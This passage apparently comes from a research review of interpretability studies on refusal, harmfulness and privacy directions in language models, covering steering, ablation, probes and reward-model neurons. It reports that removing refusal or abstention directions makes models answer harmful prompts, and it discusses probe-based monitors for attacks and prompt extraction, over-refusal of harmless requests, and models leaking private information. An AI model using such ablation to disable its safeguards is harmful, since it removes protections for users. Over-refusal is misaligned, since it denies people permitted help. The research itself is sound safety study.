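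In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct directions with some structure, since the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But ten of the eleven sets use the same pool of benign prompts, which alone can produce a cosine of about 0.5. For example, if the benign average is (0, 0, 1) and the averages for two unrelated kinds of refusal are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), subtracting the benign average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Each has length √2 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 0.5.

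The interventions are more informative. Joad and colleagues steered the models on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction. For example, the direction for prompts that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while the safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality.

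They describe the directions as a shared control knob. The overlap between the directions could explain this. If refusal depends on the projection onto one direction, then steering far enough along any direction that overlaps with it will cause refusal. At the reported steering strengths, the models refused nearly everything, which would also hide smaller differences between the directions.

Ablation gave less uniform results. The table shows how often it made the models answer harmful prompts that they had refused before.

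| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eleven, one at a time (range) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all eleven sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The bottom row still partly supports Arditi and colleagues' account. The mixed direction is a single direction, and removing it eliminated most refusals in all three models. It seems that one direction can account for most refusals, but that researchers need varied examples to find it.

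Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations in Gemma and Llama into features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. One of these specialised features was associated with terse replies such as "I don't understand", and another with legal disclaimers. On this view, each of the eleven directions combines the same core features with a different set of specialised ones.

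Other methods also find more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a gradient-based search, which adjusts a candidate direction step by step, and reports several independent directions that mediate refusal. It also reports "concept cones", each made up of all the combinations of a few directions with non-negative weights, and finds that these combinations mediate refusal too. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how training to refuse jailbreaks shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. It reports that one dominant direction governed refusal, while several smaller ones represented distinct, interpretable features.

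The main direction may be more dominant in some models than in others. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares the changes that alignment training makes to activations on safety-related prompts with those it makes on control prompts. The main axis of the difference between the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

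### Whether harmfulness is one concept

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) divides harm much more finely, training a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds. The probes were accurate in every category, but each was trained on only ten prompts from its category and ten harmless ones. Probes trained on different samples of that size would differ even if they detected the same concept, so the 55 directions may not represent 55 distinct concepts.

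A larger experiment followed seven kinds of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. It used 1,000 harmful prompts per category and 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the final chat model. The directions for the seven categories never merged. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster, and the direction for privacy violations was the clearest outlier. The privacy direction moved somewhat closer to the direction for general harm when instruction training began, but remained separate from it in the final model.

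The separation between privacy and harm may come from the data, so it doesn't establish that a model's privacy concept can be read separately from harm. The privacy direction already distinguished privacy violations from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the untrained network, which could not have learned what privacy is. It still did so after a language model had reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary. The prompts must therefore differ in some feature other than meaning, perhaps sentence structure.

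The study also compared privacy violations with ordinary instructions. It did not hold the information fixed while changing the recipient or the terms on which someone had shared it. A direction found this way might respond to a request for a stranger's bank details but not to the manager's question about Dana, which is inappropriate only because of how the assistant got the note.

### Refusing and not knowing

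Models also decline questions because they lack the knowledge to answer. Several 2026 studies compare these refusals with safety refusals, and their results range from almost no overlap to a great deal.

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) extracted a direction for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and found the two directions nearly orthogonal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of prompts that share a template and found a modest overlap between the directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched its prompts even more closely and found the directions strongly aligned.

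| Study | Models | Cosine between the two directions | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 (at most 0.18) | Average over all layers |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | Layers where steering works best |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with and without extra refusal training | 0.70–0.79 | Layer with the highest cosine |

The choice of layer explains only some of this gap, since even Aaliyan's highest value is far below those of Son and colleagues. The choice of examples probably matters more. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. One of their templates asks how to find the phone number of a target who is fictional in the knowledge version and real but sensitive in the safety version, and each version has a control that the model should answer. Itai and colleagues matched prompts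 only within each pair. Their knowledge pairs are factual questions about real or invented things, while a typical safety pair changes a request for help picking a lock into one for a weekly meal plan, which changes the topic as well as the harm.

Unrelated differences of this kind lower the cosine. Suppose both kinds of refusal share the component (1, 0, 0), but one set of examples adds a topic difference of (0, 2, 0) and the other adds (0, 0, 2). The directions become (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and their cosine is 1/5, although the refusal components are identical. Close matching could instead raise the cosine, because Son and colleagues made both kinds of control by editing out whatever triggers the refusal, and those edits may have other things in common.

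They also split each direction into a part along the common direction, with length 0.92 to 0.95, and a perpendicular remainder, with length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine between the directions, so they aren't further evidence of sharing. If two unit vectors have cosine c, each has a projection of length √((1 + c)/2) onto the line halfway between them, which is 0.71 even for orthogonal vectors.

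Son and colleagues trained a probe on safety refusals, and it classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, about as well as it classified new safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. They conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction, so badly placed thresholds could explain part of the gap.

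Intervention results also conflict on whether the two directions are independent. When Aaliyan ablated the safety direction in Llama, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while refusals for lack of knowledge rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. By contrast, Itai and colleagues found that steering along either direction in Qwen3-4B affected both behaviours.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined directions from three kinds of harmless but unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises). They compared the shared component with the safety-refusal direction in models from three families. The two directions were only partly aligned, and adding them produced different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama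 claimed there was no record of any such person if the shared component was added, but said it could not provide the information if the safety-refusal direction was added.

Yet subtracting the direction for unanswerable questions made the models answer 72–100% of harmful requests. When Lim and colleagues removed its overlap with the safety direction before subtracting it, the effect weakened in two of the three models but did not disappear in any. So directions derived entirely from harmless questions can undermine safety refusals, and their overlap with the safety direction doesn't fully explain why.

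This need not contradict Aaliyan, who removed the safety direction and looked for an effect on the other behaviour, whereas Lim and colleagues did the reverse. The interventions also differ in strength. Ablation sets a projection to zero, while Lim and colleagues subtracted a vector 65% as long as a typical activation in Llama and Qwen, which could disturb much else in the model.

### Compliance and helpfulness

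A model that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. In another case, the model confidently gave a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After they added a direction for ambiguous questions, it asked which bill the user meant, which was more helpful than the wrong answer.

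The studies above compare harm with harmlessness, or refusal with compliance, so none of them isolates helpfulness. Reversing a harmfulness direction gives a direction towards the average harmless request. It need not point towards answers that serve the user well, since a harmless answer can still be unhelpful.

Adding and subtracting such a direction may not have opposite effects either. In the Olmo experiment, the final model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding a harmfulness direction could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting it lowered them only modestly. The study measured refusal, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the direction improved any answers.

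To find a helpfulness direction in an assistant, researchers would need to compare responses that all comply but differ in usefulness. In Dana's case, "she is on leave until Thursday" and "she is away at the moment" both answer the manager without revealing the diagnosis, but only the first lets him plan the week. The pairs would also need to match in length and detail, since researchers could easily mistake a direction that tracks length for one that tracks helpfulness.

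### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Reward models offer another way to study helpfulness. A reward model takes in a prompt and a finished response and gives a single score, which developers use to train an assistant. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has preferred one to the other. If r(p, y) is its score for response y to prompt p, training raises the probability it gives to the person's choice:

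P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻))

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained each language model on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both, with three random seeds for each combination. In one example, a request concerning an email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher than an informative response, apparently because answering would violate someone's privacy. The helpfulness model and the model trained on both scored the informative response higher than the refusal, but the model trained on both gave it a lower score than the helpfulness model did.

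They then looked for the neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that matter for each objective. They ranked neurons by average activation on that objective's data and took the top 10%. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 percentage points and raised it on helpfulness tasks by about one point. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

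The 12-point average combines large changes in both directions. Accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on six of the eight harmlessness tasks and rose by about 25 and 27 points on the other two, where the right response is to answer. The pattern is clear on XSTest, a collection of prompts that test for exaggerated caution. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of single-objective model before and after its own neurons were removed.

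| Reward model | Prompts it should refuse | Prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% → 71.2% | 5.8% → 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% → 27.5% | 91.4% → 70.1% |

Tanwar and Atanasova read such mirrored changes as evidence that the neurons for one objective inhibit the other. But the same pattern could also appear if ablation merely made the scores less decisive. The harmlessness models start out preferring refusals almost everywhere and the helpfulness models start out preferring answers, so less decisive scores would weaken both preferences. All four results move towards 50%, the score for guessing between two responses, as do nearly all the large changes on their other tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that scores for preferred and rejected responses moved closer to zero after ablation, which fits this explanation. The neurons clearly matter, since removing them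 had more effect than removing random ones, but this does not show that they suppress the opposing objective.

About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness were selected for both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. However, some extra overlap is likely even if many of the shared neurons have little to do with either value. A neuron that is highly active on all kinds of text would qualify for both sets, and all the models started from the same few language models.

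The shared neurons seem important in the models trained on both objectives. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points on either set of tasks.

To test for conflict more directly, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness model and then, separately, from a harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if the two changes moved performance in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The shared neurons thus seem to encode opposing preferences about when to refuse, but they show little sign of conflict in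 judging ordinary answers.

A conflict in a reward model doesn't imply the same conflict in the assistant trained with it. The reward model scores finished responses, while the assistant generates its response one token at a time. The two have separate weights after training, and the assistant learns only from the scores, so it need not develop similar neurons. A reward model's poor balance between two objectives could still lead the assistant to refuse too often or too rarely, but it wouldn't show how the assistant represents the choice.

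### Over-refusal

The most familiar drawback of training a model to be both helpful and harmless is that it wrongly refuses some requests. The clustering result from Zhao and colleagues suggests that lowering the score on the refusal direction is too crude a remedy, because wrongly and rightly refused requests look alike at the end of the prompt. The evidence that a wrongly refused request is harmless lies at the end of the request itself, so a correction would have to use the readings from both positions. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier on the harmfulness reading, partly for this purpose.

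Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Removing it also made the models answer harmful prompts they had previously refused: 73.5% of them for Qwen, 32.9% for Llama 3 and only 4% for Gemma 2. The features behind mistaken and justified refusals therefore seem to overlap heavily in some models and much less in others.

A model may also refuse harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence with sensitive phrasing or classifying the sentiment of an offensive review. Research on such cases has found that removing one refusal direction for every task is not enough to correct over-refusal, and that the correction has to depend on the task. In a conflict between privacy and helpfulness, a steering vector that stops an assistant from refusing to translate a medical note might therefore do nothing useful when a manager asks about the note.

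### Overlap in the weights

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examines subspaces of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and unlike activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next. A subspace of the weights is a set of possible changes to the model itself. The paper reports that the changes that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, so its experiments could not isolate a set of weight changes that strengthened only safe behaviour.

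Safety and usefulness could still have separate directions in the activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix W, which turns one request's activation into (1, 0), expressing privacy, and another's into (0, 1), expressing helpfulness. Doubling W changes these outputs to (2, 0) and (0, 2). This single change to the weights strengthens both concepts, but their directions are still at right angles, so a probe can read each without the other. The weight result matters mainly to developers who want to retrain a model without eroding its safety. It would not prevent them from reading the two concepts separately while the model runs.

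## Probing and steering studies of privacy

Wang and colleagues look for privacy using pairs of scenarios that contain the same information but differ in who receives it and on what terms. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a specialist to plan treatment in one scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the other. The Olmo experiment did not use pairs of this kind.

### Reading a judgement about privacy

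They generated 500 such pairs from templates, covering ten types of information, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Each scenario sits in a template that prompts the model to judge whether the practice is acceptable and ends with "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". They read the activation at the last token, just before the model completes the sentence.

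In all four models, a logistic probe on these activations reached an AUROC of 1 at its best layer. The templates make this easy, since a word such as "dinner" or "casual" can reveal the label. CONFAIDE, a separate benchmark of privacy scenarios, is a harder test because its wording is different. A probe trained only on the synthetic pairs scored up to 0.84 on one CONFAIDE tier. The score started at 0.56 and rose steadily with depth, so it doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of layer.

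The probe may be detecting the model's verdict rather than the features of the information flow that led to it. The next word after the template is likely to be something like "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the activation at the end of the template helps determine which. The result is good evidence that these models can judge privacy when asked to, but it doesn't show whether they form the same judgement without being asked.

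### Whether privacy is a single direction

Wang and colleagues conclude that privacy is not a single direction, because the first principal component of the differences within pairs scored 0.43 on CONFAIDE, slightly worse than guessing. The first three components together scored 0.77, and the first five or ten scored slightly lower.

A binary logistic probe also uses a single direction, since two activations with the same projection onto its weights w get the same prediction. Only movement along w changes the probe's output. Wang and colleagues describe its decision boundary as multi-dimensional, but so is any flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions. One well-chosen direction therefore did better (0.84) than three principal components (0.77). The experiment seems to show that the direction of greatest variance is the wrong one to use, rather than that one direction is too few.

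One weakness of the principal-component method is that, as described, it centres the differences first, which removes whatever change the pairs share. If moving from an inappropriate flow to an appropriate one changes the activation by (6, 2) in one pair and by (6, −2) in another, centring removes the shared change of (6, 0). The main component is then (0, 1), along which the two pairs move in opposite directions. Centring can't have removed the whole signal, since the same method scored above 0.90 on the synthetic pairs in deeper layers, but it could still help explain why the first component transferred badly.

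Contextual integrity gives a reason to expect more than one direction. It is appropriate to send a diagnosis to the company doctor but not the manager, and a duty roster to the manager but not the doctor. If a model represented only the information type and the recipient, each as +1 or −1, no weighted sum of the two could separate appropriate flows from inappropriate ones. By the end of the judgement template, however, the model may have combined them into a single judgement that one direction can represent. Researchers could check whether other directions also carry this information by removing the probe's direction and training a new probe on what remains.

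Some evidence also suggests that steering along one direction can affect privacy. In *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues built a dataset from a legal taxonomy of privacy harms. They computed the difference in means between 500 cases that violate privacy and 500 that involve it without violating it, such as parents using a baby monitor. They then added this direction to one layer in each of 12 models, searching for the best layer and strength for each.

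Eleven of the models became better at recognising violations, and eight gave safer answers to privacy questions. On each of two sets of CONFAIDE questions, seven models improved, while four got worse on one set and five on the other. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. So a single direction had an uneven effect, and the search over layers and strengths may make that effect look larger than it is.

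### Testing the parameters separately

Wang and colleagues also ask whether information type, recipient and transmission principle occupy separate subspaces. For each parameter, they wrote 100 base scenarios and made five versions of each, changing only that parameter. In one recipient scenario, the person who asks a coworker about Jordan's health is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist, depending on the version.

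They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. Each parameter has five groups, one per value, and separating five groups takes at most four directions, so each parameter gets a four-dimensional subspace. They projected every parameter's examples into every subspace and trained a classifier to predict the parameter's value. Its accuracy was 100% when the examples and the subspace belonged to the same parameter and 19–27% otherwise, compared with 20% for guessing.

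The words that fill the gaps could produce this pattern by themselves. A subspace that distinguishes "journalist" from "stranger" will identify the recipient perfectly but be useless for identifying the information type, because the recipient stays the same while the information type changes. Three gaps unrelated to privacy, such as a city, a colour and a day of the week, would probably give the same result.

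Overfitting may also contribute to the perfect scores. Wang and colleagues appear to fit each subspace to all 500 examples and hold some out only when they later train the classifier. With 500 examples and about 4,000 dimensions, discriminant analysis can separate even five arbitrary groups. Repeating the test with shuffled values would show how much of the score comes from overfitting.

They also compared the main components for the three parameters. The cosines between these were lower than the cosines between main components from random thirds of all 1,500 examples. But the random thirds all contain much the same mixture of examples, so their main components should be nearly identical, and almost any three datasets with different content would have lower cosines.

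Testing whether the subspaces represent the privacy norm would be more informative. If the recipient subspace represents who may know a diagnosis, it should place a company doctor near the consulting specialist and a manager near the employer, even though the words differ. If the information is a duty roster instead, the model should combine the same recipient information with the new information type and reach different verdicts about who may know it.

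### The gap between knowing and acting

Wang and colleagues tested whether models act on their judgements by giving 200 role-play scenarios to Llama 3.1, such as a team lunch where one person asks about another. Sharing the information is inappropriate in half of them. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and found leaks in 85 of the 200 scenarios (42.5%). If only the inappropriate half can produce a leak, Llama leaked in 85 of those 100. On 270 CONFAIDE scenarios about confidences among several people, the leak rate was 23.7% for Llama 2, 24.1% for Llama 3.1, 25.9% for Mistral and 38.5% for Qwen.

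Studies of model outputs alone find a similar gap. *Privacy in Action* (2025) notes that models often recognise information as private but still leak it when they generate text. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle images, Qwen3-VL-30B answered questions about privacy norms well but leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them.

The gap is hard to quantify because an AUROC and a leakage rate measure different things. The same problem arises in a medical triage study, *Interpretability without actionability*, in which Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases. A probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but even a probe that ranks every hazardous case above every benign one can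 flag any share of the hazards, depending on the threshold.

The triage probe may also have detected the source of a case. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier based only on source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

For privacy, the comparison also involves two different tasks. The probes are applied when the model is asked for a judgement, while the leaks occur when it is asked to reply as a character. Wang and colleagues report no probe scores for the role-play prompts. On those prompts, the model may represent the flow of information as inappropriate and answer anyway, or it may not form that judgement unless asked. A monitor could catch the leak only in the first case.

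A direction may not keep its meaning in role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic probes on Gemma 3 27B to recognise either factual or ethical answers to yes/no questions. When they added a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives two reversed answers, both readings flipped, so that false answers projected further along the "factual" direction than true ones.

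They next trained a factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples so that it would work on both. This probe still flipped during a conversation about whether the model is conscious, but only for questions on that topic. Its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A probe trained on privacy judgements might flip similarly when the model plays a gossiping colleague, but these experiments did not cover privacy.

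A direct test would apply the judgement probe at the end of each role-play prompt and compare its readings on prompts that lead to a leak with its readings on those that don't. The judging and acting scenarios should match, as they do in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of moral choices. The study has the model judge a situation in the third person, then puts the model in the same situation as the agent and logs what it does.

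The abstract of *PrivGate*, a framework presented at the ICML 2026 conference, reports that models linearly encode privacy sensitivity even while they generate text that breaks the privacy norm. This suggests that at least part of the relevant information is present in the model during a leak. However, sensitive information can still be appropriate to share. Dana's diagnosis, for example, is just as sensitive when she has agreed to share it with the company doctor.

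### Steering along three parameters

If a model already encodes the right judgement, steering might make its output reflect it. This worked poorly in triage. In the best result Basu and colleagues report for Qwen, steering corrected 19 of the 79 cases where the model had missed a hazard and disrupted 4 of the 65 where it had caught one.

Wang and colleagues report much larger effects for privacy. They take a principal component from each parameter's examples, scale it to length 1, and add all three directions in five layers:

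h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

The table gives leakage for Llama 3.1 with these directions, and with a single direction from the logistic probe.

| Direction added | Role-play scenarios, α = 1 | CONFAIDE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 24.1% |
| Probe direction | 21.5% | 47.4% |
| Information type only | 23.0% | 58.5% |
| Recipient only | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Transmission principle only | 27.5% | 53.3% |
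| All three parameters | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the last role-play result as 5.0% in some places and 0.5% in others. Only 0.5% fits the 98.8% reduction it also reports, because a drop from 42.5% to 5.0% would be a reduction of 88.2%.

On CONFAIDE, steering along any one parameter's direction more than doubled leakage, while steering along all three together nearly eliminated it. Wang and colleagues infer that the directions are complementary. They argue that the unsteered model already complies in part, that steering along one parameter disrupts this partial compliance, and that only all three together cover the whole norm. In the role-play scenarios, however, each direction reduced leakage on its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that violations in those scenarios are more predictable, so partial coverage is enough.

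Steering strength could explain part of the difference. Three unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length √3, so the combined steering vector is about 1.7 times as long as a single one at the same α. Strength matters on CONFAIDE, where the probe direction raised leakage to 47.4% at α = 0.5 but lowered it to 21.9% at α = 1. A fair comparison would use the same total length for every intervention.

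The loss of general usefulness casts more doubt on the result. Appendix H of the paper describes a test on 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy, in which GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Helpfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| Probe direction, α = 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| All three parameters, α = 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.53 | 1.51 |
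| Probe direction, α = 1 | 1.07 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| All three parameters, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weakest steering strength tested cut leakage to 2.6% but left the model almost useless for ordinary tasks. Leakage may have fallen because the model was writing nonsense. The paper suggests that tuning the strength of each direction separately could limit the damage, but it reports no setting that both protects privacy and keeps the model useful.

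Their norm compliance rate counts incoherent replies as failures, so it should have reflected this problem. Yet it was 90% for the role-play scenarios at α = 1, where the same steering reduced every rating of ordinary answers to the minimum. Either the steering does little damage in conversations about secrets, or the judge rated incoherent replies as appropriate. The judge's prompt included the rule that the assistant should not reveal the information, which may have made the judge lenient towards replies that revealed nothing.

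The method is also unstable. Steering along all three parameters at α = 1 cut Mistral's leakage on CONFAIDE from 25.9% to 1.9%, but raised Llama 2's from 23.7% to 43.3%. When another experiment extracted directions for all five parameters of contextual integrity, steering Llama 3.1 along information type alone gave 50.0% leakage in the role-play scenarios, compared with 23.0% at the same strength in the three-parameter version. Wang and colleagues choose the layers by the combined size of all the directions, so the two versions may have steered different layers. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and a reversed direction would steer the model the wrong way.

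Steering with all five directions left 16.0% leakage, which Wang and colleagues treat as support for leaving out the sender and the subject. The result may only show that adding two noisy directions disrupts the steering. It doesn't establish whether a model represents the sender's role in a privacy norm.

### Steering written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can reveal private information even if the answer doesn't. In one example, an assistant helping with film recommendations is asked about the user's health. It refuses to answer, but its reasoning mentions the user's sleep apnoea.

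Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, try to prevent leaks of private information in a model's reasoning with a single direction. They sort the model's own outputs by whether the reasoning leaks, and compute the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. They then shift that token's final-layer activation along this direction. The table shows the results on 2,912 test cases.

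| Model | Reasoning that leaks | Utility of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.812 → 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.758 → 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.106 → 0.109 |

The effects are modest, but the two larger models stayed useful. The DeepSeek model scored so low on utility, with or without steering, that its low leakage is little evidence that it protects privacy.

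If the edit changes the output of the final layer, no later attention step can carry the change to other tokens, so the edit can directly affect only the first token of the reasoning. Later tokens would change only because the first one did. The direction might therefore work by making the reasoning open more cautiously, even if it doesn't represent privacy.

### Reading risk and intent

Other methods read activations without changing them. *PrivGate* derives a risk score from the residual stream and makes the model reason explicitly about privacy only when the score is high. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, it achieved an average relative reduction in leakage of 62.6%. For example, a model that leaked in 40% of cases would leak in about 15%. It used 15.9% more tokens, and the paper's abstract gives no figure for helpfulness. The extra reasoning could lead an assistant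 to the answer that suits both Dana and her manager, but it could also make the assistant too cautious, as Microsoft's prompt seems to have done with Mistral.

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) trains a logistic probe to recognise requests for information that the assistant's instructions forbid it to share. If the probe's score is high, the system refuses before the model replies. In the main scenario, an insurance agent asks about a patient. The assistant may share information such as policy details and current conditions, but not the rest of the patient's history. In three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the probes were close to 100% accurate in all but the first few layers.

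This test may be easier than it looks. Its 16,000 examples combine only 40 malicious and 40 benign prompts with 200 patient profiles. Das and Fioretto ensure that no combination of prompt and profile appears in both training and test data. But if they split the combinations at random, nearly every test prompt also appeared in training with another patient's profile.

The recipient never changes within the scenario either, so the probe can succeed by recognising which topics are off limits. In another experiment that supports this reading, they trained separate probes to recognise requests for particular attributes, and a weighted combination of these probes detected violations with up to 98% accuracy. A filter like this might flag a question about Dana's diagnosis whether it came from her manager or from the company doctor she had agreed to see.

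The score for attacks that unfold over a conversation is the sum of the turn-to-turn changes in the activation along a learned direction. This sum equals the last projection minus the first, so the path in between doesn't affect it. For example, if the projection goes from 1 to 2 to 5 to 9, the changes are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8, or 9 minus 1.

With thresholds fitted to similar conversations, this score detected all the insurance attacks within three turns. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but even one false alarm among the 800 test turns would be 0.125%. A rate of 5% would fit one false alarm among the 20 benign test conversations.

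*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect attacks, which is different from predicting leaks. The method appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to a request, then scores the risk using the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. Across eleven models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, the score separated unfamiliar attacks from ordinary questions with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

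Steering along an internal direction related to leakage changed both this score and how much the models leaked, so the two are connected. But the training labels mark attacks, including those that fail. Das and Fioretto's labels likewise mark what the user wants, not what the model would reveal.

The methods also differ in what they cost the user.

| Method | What it does | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
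|---|---|---|---|
| Three directions (Wang and colleagues) | Changes activations in five layers | CONFAIDE leakage 24.1% → 2.6% in Llama 3.1 | Helpfulness 4.58 → 1.04 out of 5 |
| SALT (Batra and colleagues) | Changes one token's activation | 18–31% fewer leaks in reasoning | Utility between 6% lower and 4% higher |
| *PrivGate* | Reads risk, then triggers reasoning | 62.6% less leakage on average | 15.9% more tokens |
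| NeuroFilter (Das and Fioretto) | Reads intent, then refuses | No single-turn insurance attack got past it in a 7B model | No false alarms in the same test |

A filter that raises no false alarms can still make the assistant less helpful. When it correctly flags the manager's question about Dana, he gets a refusal, even though the assistant could have told him when she will return.

### Whether harmfulness probes carry over to privacy

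Das and Fioretto also trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 attack prompts and 2,000 benign ones from the WildJailbreak dataset. On the insurance requests in GPT-OSS 20B, its accuracy did not exceed 65% in any layer and was close to chance in several. The probe's direction seems to have carried little information about the violation, because forbidden and permitted requests had nearly indistinguishable projections onto it. A badly placed threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

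Das and Fioretto made the test harder by matching the permitted requests to the attacks in style, so a probe that had learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks would respond to both. The subject matter was also very different from that of most harmful requests. An insurance agent's question about an old illness, for example, is a violation only because of the assistant's instructions.

The result agrees with the Olmo experiment, in which privacy was the clearest outlier among seven kinds of harm. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier whose hazard categories include privacy violations, had similar trouble. When given the privacy rules for the insurance scenario, it caught every single-turn attack but also flagged 76% of the permitted requests.

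A probe for one kind of privacy violation may not detect another kind. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the direction for the insurance scenario had an average cosine of zero with the direction for a scheduling scenario, in which the assistant must not reveal when someone is busy. This is unsurprising if each probe mainly detects forbidden topics, since medical history and calendar entries have little in common. The model could still have a general concept of privacy, because each probe could have separated its training examples without it. Wang and colleagues' probe did transfer from synthetic pairs to CONFAIDE. Its training pairs covered ten types of information, and the topic stayed the same within each pair. Training on such pairs may matter more for transfer than the choice of probe.

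## Disagreement between probes for different moral theories

Disagreement between probes for rival values is one possible sign of a conflict. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested this idea with moral theories, using the ETHICS benchmark from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). The benchmark has separate datasets for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences for well-being), virtue (character), justice and commonsense morality.

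They studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each theory, they trained a logistic probe at every layer on the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the probe's own dataset peaked at about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. The prompts never name a theory. They all end with the answer choices A and B, but each dataset has its own question.

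| Dataset | What the prompt presents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A scenario and an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios in random order | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | A behaviour and a trait | Does the behaviour reflect the trait? |
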